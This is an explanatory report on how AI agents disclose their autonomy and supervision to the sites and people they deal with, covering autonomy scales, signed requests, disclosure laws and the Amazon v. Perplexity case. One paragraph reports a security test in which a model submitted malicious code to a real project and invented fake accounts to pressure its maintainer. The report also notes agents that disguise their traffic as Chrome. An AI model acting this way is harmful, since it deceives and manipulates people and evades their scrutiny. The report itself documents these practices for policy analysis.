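# How AI agents signal their autonomy and human supervision to the parties they deal with

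## What an agent can tell the party it deals with

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages and making payments. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have no agreed definition, but most descriptions include pursuing a goal with little human input. Consumers now use agents to research products, look for deals and buy things. These dealings used to have a person at each end. Now that one end may be an agent, the counterparty (the person, business, website or other agent it deals with) may want to know something about it.

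A traveller might ask an agent to find and buy a ticket for a trip next Friday, and the agent might choose one for $240. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts. The company that runs the agent and sets its permissions is the deployer. A traveller who ran the software on a laptop at home would be both. The seller sees almost none of this arrangement. Its server receives a web request, a short message that asks for a page or submits a form, along with a network address, a line of text naming the browser, a passenger's name and a means of payment. A traveller using the site by hand would send much the same message.

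Sellers have started to care about the difference, but they disagree about what to do. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). The ban applies to unauthorised third-party agents, according to a Slashdot item of the same title (2026). A day later four companies, including Mastercard and the travel-technology firm Travelport, announced that an agent had found, booked, paid for and ticketed a real flight with a major airline. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that this was a trial and not yet a public service. Some online shops also accept shopping agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents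 are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

A seller can apply either policy only if it knows what sent the request. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a post for the research group GovAI, Chan observed that a third party might not know it is dealing with an agent. If it did know, it could refuse to deal with the agent or check more carefully what the agent sends.

### Five things the seller might want to know

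Whether the buyer is a machine is only one of the seller's possible questions. There are at least five:

- whether it is dealing with a machine;
- who answers for that machine, meaning a person or company the seller can reach if the payment fails or the booking is wrong;
- what the principal has authorised: this ticket, any ticket under $300, or only a look at the prices;
- the agent's autonomy level, which is how much its design and settings let it do without a person's input;
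- its supervision status, which is whether a person is reviewing, approving or able to stop what it is doing in this interaction.

Whether a buyer is an AI agent, who is responsible for it, and what its user authorized are separate questions. A seller who knows for certain that a machine placed an order may still not know whether it belongs to a large company with a legal department or runs on a rented server that nobody will admit to owning. Even when a reputable company takes responsibility for an agent, the agent may exceed its authority, for example by mistakenly buying a ticket when its user asked it only to compare fares. A traveller can also give clear permission to an agent on a home computer while nothing in the agent's request connects it to anyone the seller could call.

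Authority and autonomy are just as loosely related. A traveller can grant wide authority ("anything under $300 on Friday") to an agent that still asks before every click. A teenager using a parent's card can approve each step of a purchase that the parent never allowed, in which case the agent has a low autonomy level and close supervision but no authority. Supervision can also be present when the autonomy level is high, if the traveller happens to be watching and is ready to stop the agent. An agent with a lower autonomy level, which must ask before paying, may still spend twenty minutes comparing fares and holding a seat unsupervised while its user is at lunch.

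The other questions don't depend on the buyer being a machine either. If a human assistant had bought the ticket, the seller could ask who employs the assistant, what the employer allowed, how much latitude the assistant has and whether the employer looked at the order. Sellers seldom ask, and arguments over whether agents should have to announce themselves rely heavily on this comparison.

### Five levels of autonomy

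The vocabulary for describing levels of autonomy is fairly well developed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and sorts agents by the role that remains for the user. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has less autonomy than a weak one that does a simple task alone. It also distinguishes autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only call a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody checking, has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

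The paper illustrates the levels with a research assignment that one agent, with the same model and tools, handles in five different ways. It is written for developers and describes the user's side. Applied to the ticket example, the levels also imply something about the seller's side.

| Level | The user is | What the user does | What the seller faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions; the agent helps on request | In effect the traveller, who chose the fare with some help |
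| 2 | a collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Traveller and agent by turns, perhaps within one session |
| 3 | a consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads; may have no way to take over directly | The agent, working to wishes the traveller has recently expressed |
| 4 | an approver | Steps in only for obstacles, passwords and sign-off on consequential actions | The agent, which picked the ticket alone; a person has agreed to the payment only if payments need sign-off |
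| 5 | an observer | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent alone; no person approved this order and none can correct it midway |

A seller who learns that an agent is at "level 4" should not assume that a person approves its purchases. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so the approver of the $240 purchase could be another agent, and a person might be two or three steps further back.

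The same label can also mean different things to different authors. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the same five levels but describes a level 5 at which the human monitors and can intervene, whereas in the original the user can only switch the agent off. Some scales in Lassiter and Bent's survey name the AI's role instead of the user's. On those, a "consultant" is a machine that advises a person, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a person who advises a machine. A level number or role name is therefore not much use to a seller who doesn't know which scale it comes from.

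*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, the kind most likely to visit a ticket seller's site, operated at levels 4 and 5 and gave the user little chance to intervene once a task had begun. ChatGPT Agent, which asked for approval at checkout, ranged from level 2 to level 4.

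### A level lasts, supervision shifts

An agent's autonomy level is set by its design. Developers decide which actions make the agent pause, whether the user can take over and what the stop button does, and those choices apply to every purchase until someone changes the software or its settings. The level can therefore be recorded in advance, and Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies record it in autonomy certificates.

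An agent's supervision status can change within a session, even though the product and its autonomy level stay the same. An OpenAI spokesperson explained in Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales* that ChatGPT's agent could book flights but had the user take over at sensitive steps such as payment. If it buys the $240 ticket this way, perhaps nobody is watching while it searches and fills in the passenger's name, and a minute later a person is typing in a card number. The seller receives both requests in the same session.

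Supervision can change even within a session. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve individual actions, but since August 2026 new sessions on most of its subscription plans start by default in "auto mode", where an automated check reviews each action instead. Users can switch modes with a keystroke, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The program also returns to manual approval automatically once the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People using the same software may also supervise it differently. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, which reports on a study by Anthropic.

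The contrast is not absolute, though, because a user who changes Claude Code's mode also, strictly speaking, changes the session's autonomy level. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents cover a range of levels, sometimes inside one product. For example, an ordinary chat may be at level 1 and a "deep research" task at level 3 or above. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, rather than fix levels permanently. A declaration about supervision can go out of date within seconds, but a declared autonomy level is probably best read as a range or a ceiling that holds until the version or settings change.

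### Keys, signatures and other tools

Most proposals for informing the seller rely on a few technical tools. The basic one is a pair of keys, two mathematically linked numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the private key to produce a digital signature, a string of characters that fits only that message and that key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message, but can't use that key to make a signature. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed the message and nobody has altered it since, for example by changing $240 to $420.

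The seller has to get the public key from a source it trusts, because the test does not show that the key belongs to the company named on it. The message can also be false even if the signature is valid.

A token is a piece of data that stands in for something else. A payment token replaces a card number. An access token grants access to whoever presents it, unless the system also ties it to a particular key. Both are unrelated to the fragments of text that language models process, which are also called tokens. In the flight trial, the card number stayed in a secure vault and the payment used a token, so the agent never saw the number.

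A verifiable credential is a digital document in which an issuer signs statements about someone or something else. A government office might certify that a person is over 18, or a company might certify that an agent belongs to it. The holder keeps the document and presents it when needed, and the recipient checks it with the issuer's public key, usually without contacting the issuer. An attestation is a statement of this kind about an agent or its user, signed by a third party or by hardware.

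The user-agent string is an older and much weaker signal. It is a line of text that a browser or other program sends with each request to identify itself to a website. The "agent" in the term is the browser, and the usage predates AI agents by decades. Whoever writes the program can put anything in the string. Six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined used strings resembling those of Google's Chrome browser, which made their traffic look like a person's.

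### Asserted and verifiable signals

A user-agent string is an asserted signal, meaning that the seller can read it but has no way to check it. So is a sentence in a chat window promising that a person is reviewing the conversation. A verifiable signal is one the counterparty can check for itself, typically by testing a signature against a key it trusts. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its web requests, which let any website confirm their origin with a published public key. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or to third parties, that the agent was AI.

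It matters which fact a signal verifies. ChatGPT Agent's signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. For the $240 ticket, that would establish that the buyer is a machine and largely establish who is responsible for it. The seller would still know no more than before about what the traveller authorised or whether the traveller is watching.

A signature can also make an assertion look stronger than it is. If the deployer signs the statement "a human is supervising this purchase", the seller can verify that the deployer made the statement and may be able to hold the deployer to it later. But the seller still has only the deployer's word that anyone is supervising.

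The flight trial instead made the user's approval checkable. The user approved a specific booking and amount before payment, and a Mastercard system tied that approval to the transaction. According to FinWave Japan, the payment does not go through if the transaction differs from what the user approved, and any further purchase needs new approval from the cardholder. The airline does not need to know the agent's autonomy level for any of this. The check is simplest when the user has approved the exact purchase ("human present") rather than only set limits in advance ("human not present").

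### Four views of what the seller should learn

Many lawmakers have passed laws requiring machines to identify themselves as machines to the people they deal with. Others argue that a user's agent need not do this because it stands in for the user. Staufer and colleagues report that the AI search company Perplexity, for example, argues that assistants fetching web content for users "work just like a human assistant". A third group, including Chan, wants agents to carry identifiers that a bank or ticket seller could use to find information about the particular agent and someone responsible for it. Payment companies such as Mastercard have built systems around the idea that proof of what the principal authorised matters more than any description of the agent.

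## The view that machines must declare themselves, and the laws that require it

The European Union and more than a dozen American states have adopted some version of the view that a machine must tell people it is a machine. Supporters' first argument is that a machine that doesn't do so deceives people. Suppose the traveller's agent also emails the owner of a small guesthouse to haggle over a room. The owner replies late at night, explains why August costs more, and takes $15 off for a guest who seems nice. Every line of the agent's emails may be true, but the owner has given time and goodwill to a guest who never read the replies. Some owners would happily haggle with software and others would send it a price list, but they can't make that choice if they don't know they are dealing with software.

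An agent can open the same negotiation with 300 guesthouses and abandon 299, and most of the wasted effort falls on the owners who answer as if a person had written. Critics of required disclosure object that a human assistant would not have to announce who was typing, but a human assistant can write far fewer emails than an agent can.

In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, wants disclosure to reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and to help people decide how far to trust what they read. It also argues that people increasingly can't tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, even if they know chatbots exist.

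Machines can also pose as several people at once. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test and reported it that October (AISI 2026). The maintainer refused the code and no harm followed, but the test shows that a model can invent supporters to influence someone who doesn't know a machine is involved.

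Publishers complain mainly about the load on their websites. The News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation*, a statement from their trade group, describes local newspapers and broadcasters facing millions of bot hits a day. TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* adds that hidden bots can devalue the traffic figures that sites use to sell advertising. CNHI, a newspaper company, reported claims by New York news organisations that more than half the traffic at some news sites is not human. These figures come from supporters of a bill on the subject. They also cover bots of every kind, so they don't show how much of the load comes from agents acting for individual users.

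With companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, the concern is more that users will forget they are talking to software than that they never learn it. *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (Gioino, 2026) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul's office cited a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. Most of them presumably knew it was software. A single notice at the start probably does little for a teenager six weeks into a relationship with a chatbot, which is a reason for repeated reminders.

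### California, Utah and Maine

California's bot law, SB 1001, was the first American law of this kind. It took effect in July 2019, after public worry about automated social-media accounts. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive the other person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to use its general law on unfair competition, under which a court can impose up to $2,500 per violation.

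Given these conditions, an agent that let the guesthouse owner assume it was human but bargained honestly probably broke no rule. Private email may not count as "online" under the statute, which refers to public-facing websites and applications.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which the legislature narrowed in 2025, requires businesses that use generative AI to talk to consumers to disclose it if a consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed occupations, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked at the start of high-risk exchanges, for example when the system collects health details and gives personal advice. The state's consumer-protection division can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. A business is protected from these fines if the system identifies itself as AI at the start of the exchange and throughout.

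Maine's 2025 law bars anyone from using a chatbot or similar technology in trade with a consumer in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, unless the consumer gets clear notice that it isn't. This notice is due even if the consumer doesn't ask. A breach is an unfair trade practice, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for each intentional violation.

The Utah and Maine laws protect buyers from a seller's machine. They would not help a guesthouse owner who may want to know that a traveller has sent an agent to haggle, because in that case the buyer is the one using the machine.

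### The European Union

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act would help the owner. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The duty also applies to existing systems. The EU gave some providers a grace period until 2 December 2026, but only for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

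The agent's provider must comply if it sells the agent in the EU, wherever it is based. The traveller, as a private user, has no such duty. Providers of open-source systems must comply too, although developers who publish only components are exempt. National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

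The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law, a legal publisher, noted in a commentary on the draft guidelines. The rules for agents therefore come from the final guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The guidelines require an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things to tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A provider often can't predict whom an agent will meet. In that case, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, including someone acting for a company.

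The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Article 50(1) mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission added the duty, arguing that accountability requires it when someone delegates authority to an agent. That is sensible, but the EU's Court of Justice may not find the duty in the text.

The guidelines require a clear notice no later than the first contact. Providers can't put it only in the terms and conditions or rely on the word "assistant". A mark that only software can read is not enough on its own, so ChatGPT Agent's signed web requests would not satisfy the rule unless a person could also see a notice. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks. Providers can omit the notice where it is obvious that people are dealing with a machine, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no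 doubt. A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

The airline's position differs from the guesthouse owner's because Article 50(1) protects natural persons, and the guidelines exclude exchanges between machines whose outputs are not intended to reach a natural person. If the agent fills in the booking form and a server issues the $240 ticket, the agent probably owes the airline no notice.

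### Companion chatbots

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI system.

The laws differ in when they require disclosure. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human. It also requires reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per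 violation. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington's law will go further than the rest by requiring providers to stop their chatbots from telling any user they are human.

New York has also moved from requiring notices to prohibiting some chatbots. A law that Hochul signed on 27 October 2026 covers minors and users whose age a company has not confirmed. Companies may not offer them a chatbot that pretends to be a real person or claims human emotions. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Gioino. Under SB 1001 a company can cure the deception by disclosing the bot, but the New York law bans the pretence even if the company discloses it.

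These laws protect the chatbot's own user and have little to do with an agent's counterparty, such as a guesthouse owner bargaining by email with a stranger's agent. All except Hawaii's make exceptions for business chatbots or for other narrow uses.

### Bots that read websites

Two newer bills would protect websites. The New York legislature passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 5 June 2026. A crawler is usually a program that visits web pages to collect their contents, but *Senate Bill S9934A* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines it as any software that accesses a website, and expressly includes AI agents.

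According to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*, the bill would require any company or individual that sends a crawler to a covered news source to disclose the crawler's identity and purpose before or at the moment of access. The user-agent string would have to give the software's name and version and the company behind it. The stated purpose would have to include every way the operator might use the content. The bill covers news sources, wherever they are based, that have at least 1,000 monthly users in New York.

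Under the bill, an operator would break the law only if it used an undisclosed crawler in a way that burdened or damaged the site's operation or caused it economic harm. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Publishers could not sue under the bill, but they could subpoena internet providers and other services to identify a crawler's operator without first filing a lawsuit. That power matters because the user-agent string is only the operator's own claim, although the bill would make a false claim costly.

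Martinez and colleagues doubt that so much detail would fit in a user-agent string, and they note that the bill doesn't explain how the attorney general should identify harm. An agent that fetches one travel article for one reader hardly burdens a newspaper's server. It is unclear whether the agent causes economic harm because the reader doesn't see the advertisements.

The crawler bill still needed Governor Hochul's approval when some headlines announced a ban in June, and on 13 October 2026 Martinez and colleagues described it as awaiting her signature. Civil-liberties groups had urged her to reject it as harmful to free expression (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*). On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She called that bill an inflexible approach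 that "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The crawler bill is narrower, covering only harmful access to news sources, so her reasons don't directly apply to it.

The federal Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, would apply to websites and online services generally. Three members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026, and in September it was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*. It contains two separate prohibitions:

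- Nobody could use, or direct someone else to use, an undisclosed bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden a site's technical or commercial operation.
- Nobody could intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service, whether or not the site suffers any harm.

The rule against disguise matters more for shopping agents. The makers of agents with Chrome-like user-agent strings could argue that they chose the string so that pages would load properly, not to disguise anything. Arguments of this kind have already begun in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which Brown mentions.

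| Law or bill | Who must disclose | To whom | What and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | Anyone using a bot deceptively to sell or to influence votes | People in California, online | That it is a bot; no fixed moment | $2,500 per violation, under general law |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | Businesses and licensed professionals | Consumers and clients | That it is AI; on request, or at the start of high-risk exchanges | $2,500 per violation |
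| Maine's 2025 law | Anyone using a chatbot in trade | Consumers | That it is not human; when they could be misled | $10,000 per intentional violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers | Natural persons | That it is AI and, under the guidelines, for whom it acts; by first contact | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| New York's companion law | Chatbot operators | Their own users | That it is not human; at the start and every three hours | $15,000 a day |
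| New York's crawler bill | Operators of crawlers and agents | News sources | Software, company and purpose; by the time of access | $15,000 a day per violation, if it becomes law |
| H.R. 9915 | Anyone deploying or directing a bot | Websites and online services | Identity and purpose; when requesting access | Not in force |

### What the counterparty still doesn't learn

None of these laws or bills requires anyone to tell the counterparty how autonomous an agent is or whether a person is supervising it. Under the EU guidelines, the guesthouse owner would learn that the emails come from an AI agent acting for a named traveller, but not whether the agent can accept $95 a night without asking first, or whether the traveller has seen any of the conversation.

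The guidelines do cover supervision to some extent, but on the user's side. An agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. The Commission also suggests that digital identity wallets, which store signed credentials, could hold attestations of an agent's identity and authorisations. The owner could then check these.

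The omission makes sense because lawmakers were thinking of chatbots and social-media bots. They were concerned that people would mistake a machine for a human, which a one-sentence disclosure can correct. The question of how autonomous a machine is arises only once it can commit someone to a purchase.

Businesses also get less protection than people. SB 1001 is a partial exception because it defines "person" to include companies, but its test of intent is so demanding that this helps them little. The two crawling bills would protect websites whether or not a human looks at the traffic.

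Enforcement has been sparse. SB 1001 has produced no prominent case in seven years, and Article 50(1) has applied for only four months. At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but the allegations that Gioino describes concern dangerous advice and harm to young people, not a failure to disclose that ChatGPT is a machine. These laws are also hard to enforce through complaints, because people who mistake a machine for a human don't know they have a reason to complain.

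### When human review removes the duty

Human supervision can also determine whether the law requires disclosure at all. SB 1001 defines a bot as an account for which all or substantially all actions are not the result of a person. Utah's definition of generative AI refers to outputs produced "with limited or no human oversight". A company could therefore argue that enough human involvement takes its system outside either law.

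Article 50(1) has a similar boundary. The guidelines exempt AI-written replies that humans have properly reviewed and sent as the main participants in the conversation, but the mere possibility of human review is not enough. A traveller who reads each draft message to the guesthouse, corrects any mistakes and sends it is probably the one talking to the owner, but one who could have read the drafts and didn't is not.

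Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It explicitly exempts text that has had human review or editorial control and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count. The exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor signs off.

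California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to write messages to patients about clinical matters. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of an email and stay visible throughout an online chat. These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The state enforces the law through its health-facility licensing rules and medical boards. Unlike the EU guidelines, the statute doesn't define how thorough a review must be.

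The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell people if it uses their personal data to make decisions about them without human involvement, where those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must also explain the logic involved and the likely consequences. Of all these rules, this comes closest to disclosing supervision, because the lack of human involvement triggers the notice. But the organisation usually gives the notice when it collects the data, often in a privacy policy, so the notice describes how the process normally runs and does not show whether anyone looked at a particular case. The GDPR does not apply to a traveller using an agent for private purposes.

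There is a decent argument for these exemptions. If every AI-assisted message needed the same label, a clinic would gain nothing under the disclosure rule from having a doctor check its messages, and patients would soon stop noticing the label. The exemption gives the clinic a reason to pay for a reviewer, though it may also reward reviews that are only a formality.

The clinic gets the same reward however careful the reviewer is. Suppose a doctor has 200 AI-drafted messages to approve. At two minutes each, that takes nearly seven hours, and at five seconds each, about 17 minutes. In both cases the messages go out without a disclaimer, and patients can't tell the difference. The pressure to skim is stronger if patients trust labelled messages less, and people who approve a long run of mostly good drafts tend to read less closely anyway. Professional liability gives the doctor a reason to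 read carefully, but it mainly applies to errors that someone later discovers.

The GDPR has the best defences against token human review. Guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and warns organisations against fabricating human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The decision does not become a human one because a bank employee approves whatever the score implies.

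The Article 50(4) exemption sets a demanding standard, but a reader of an unlabelled article can't tell whether an editor met it. The guidelines partly make up for this by requiring that the public be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. Of the three, this problem is worst under AB 3030, which sets no standard for the review and doesn't require the message to name the reviewer. A patient who gets a message without a disclaimer can't tell whether a doctor wrote it, checked it carefully, skimmed it or never saw it.

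## The view that a user's agent need not announce itself

Some companies that make agents, and several civil-liberties groups, argue that an agent acting at a person's direction is that person's tool, as a browser is, and that a website has no general right to know which tools its visitors use. A customer doesn't have to tell a seller that their browser filled in their address automatically, and they think the same should hold for software that handles the whole purchase.

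Perplexity made this argument to a federal appeals court in April 2026, saying that an agent sent to shop on Amazon acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also compared its agent to autofill, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *9th Circuit Addresses Agentic AI* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Perplexity in more legal terms in its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The ACLU argued that customers may open their own accounts and look at their own orders, and that a service that does so at their request and with their consent "stands in the user's shoes". On this view, the site is still dealing with someone it has agreed to let in.

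The comparison with autofill is weakest where the agent makes choices. Autofill enters an address the traveller has already supplied into a box the traveller has already reached. An agent told to find a ticket for next Friday picks the airline, the fare and perhaps the seat, which is closer to what a human assistant does. The main issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity* became whether the law treats the agent's clicks as the user's own.

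### Amazon's complaint and the injunction

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon also says that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping and that Perplexity broke the agreement, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

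Amazon sued on 4 November 2025. According to HaystackID, which manages electronic evidence for lawyers, Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet logged into customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, putting customer data at risk. Amazon also alleged that Comet sent Google Chrome's user-agent string instead of identifying its agent.

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and also to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Even if the Assistant had declared itself, it would have broken the terms by logging in. Amazon said that an identifying string would let it block the Assistant, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Perplexity's lawyers see a commercial motive, and pointed out on the podcast Law Disrupted that purchases through the Assistant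 may bypass Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, and a company can sue if the breach costs it at least $5,000 within a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

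The judge had a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their login details with it. Her order barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of the store and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected there. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

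### How Comet reaches Amazon

The appeal depended on which computer contacts Amazon. The judges took their account of this partly from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Comet has three parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the customer's computer, and the AI systems that direct the Assistant run on Perplexity's servers. If a customer asks for a suitcase, they work as follows:

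1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's AI works out the next step and sends back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, for example by clicking on a suitcase, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the Assistant has finished. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The customer's password stays on the customer's computer, as does the cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise a logged-in customer. Amazon therefore receives requests from the customer's own machine and account, and an accurate user-agent string would be the simplest sign that software was choosing what to click.

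At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one way to see this arrangement is that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

The three judges unanimously threw out the injunction. They held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. California's law defines access more broadly, but the judges reached the same result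 because liability under it also depends on which person gains access or causes it.

Amazon argued that the Assistant works like an efficient human shopper directed by Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. That is a fair description of steps 2 to 4, and the judges agreed that the Assistant does more than passively collect data. But they read "access" as entry into a computer system, and only the customer's browser entered Amazon's system. *Power Ventures* did not bind them on this point, because the court in that case had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed that the company itself gained access.

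The judges were also wary because the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it into their own accounts. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this concern reinforced a conclusion the judges had already reached from the way Comet works.

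Amazon also fell short on the other requirements for an injunction. The judges found its claim of a worse shopping experience abstract, and thought customers would blame the Assistant for any problems because they had chosen to use it. Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the alleged security risks. The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

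Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the decision, arguing that the ruling should not "occupy the field" when there was so little other case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### What the ruling means for disclosure

The court did not decide whether an agent must disclose that it is an agent, or whether Comet may present itself as Chrome. Perplexity's refusal to send an identifying string was part of the background. As HaystackID points out, the judges did not need to settle the dispute over the string once they had found that Perplexity was not the one accessing Amazon. They also left open whether anyone had acted without authorisation, and a disguise might have mattered more to that question.

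The judges in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity considered two statutes, one product and the evidence available early in the case, and wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute" lets them bar.

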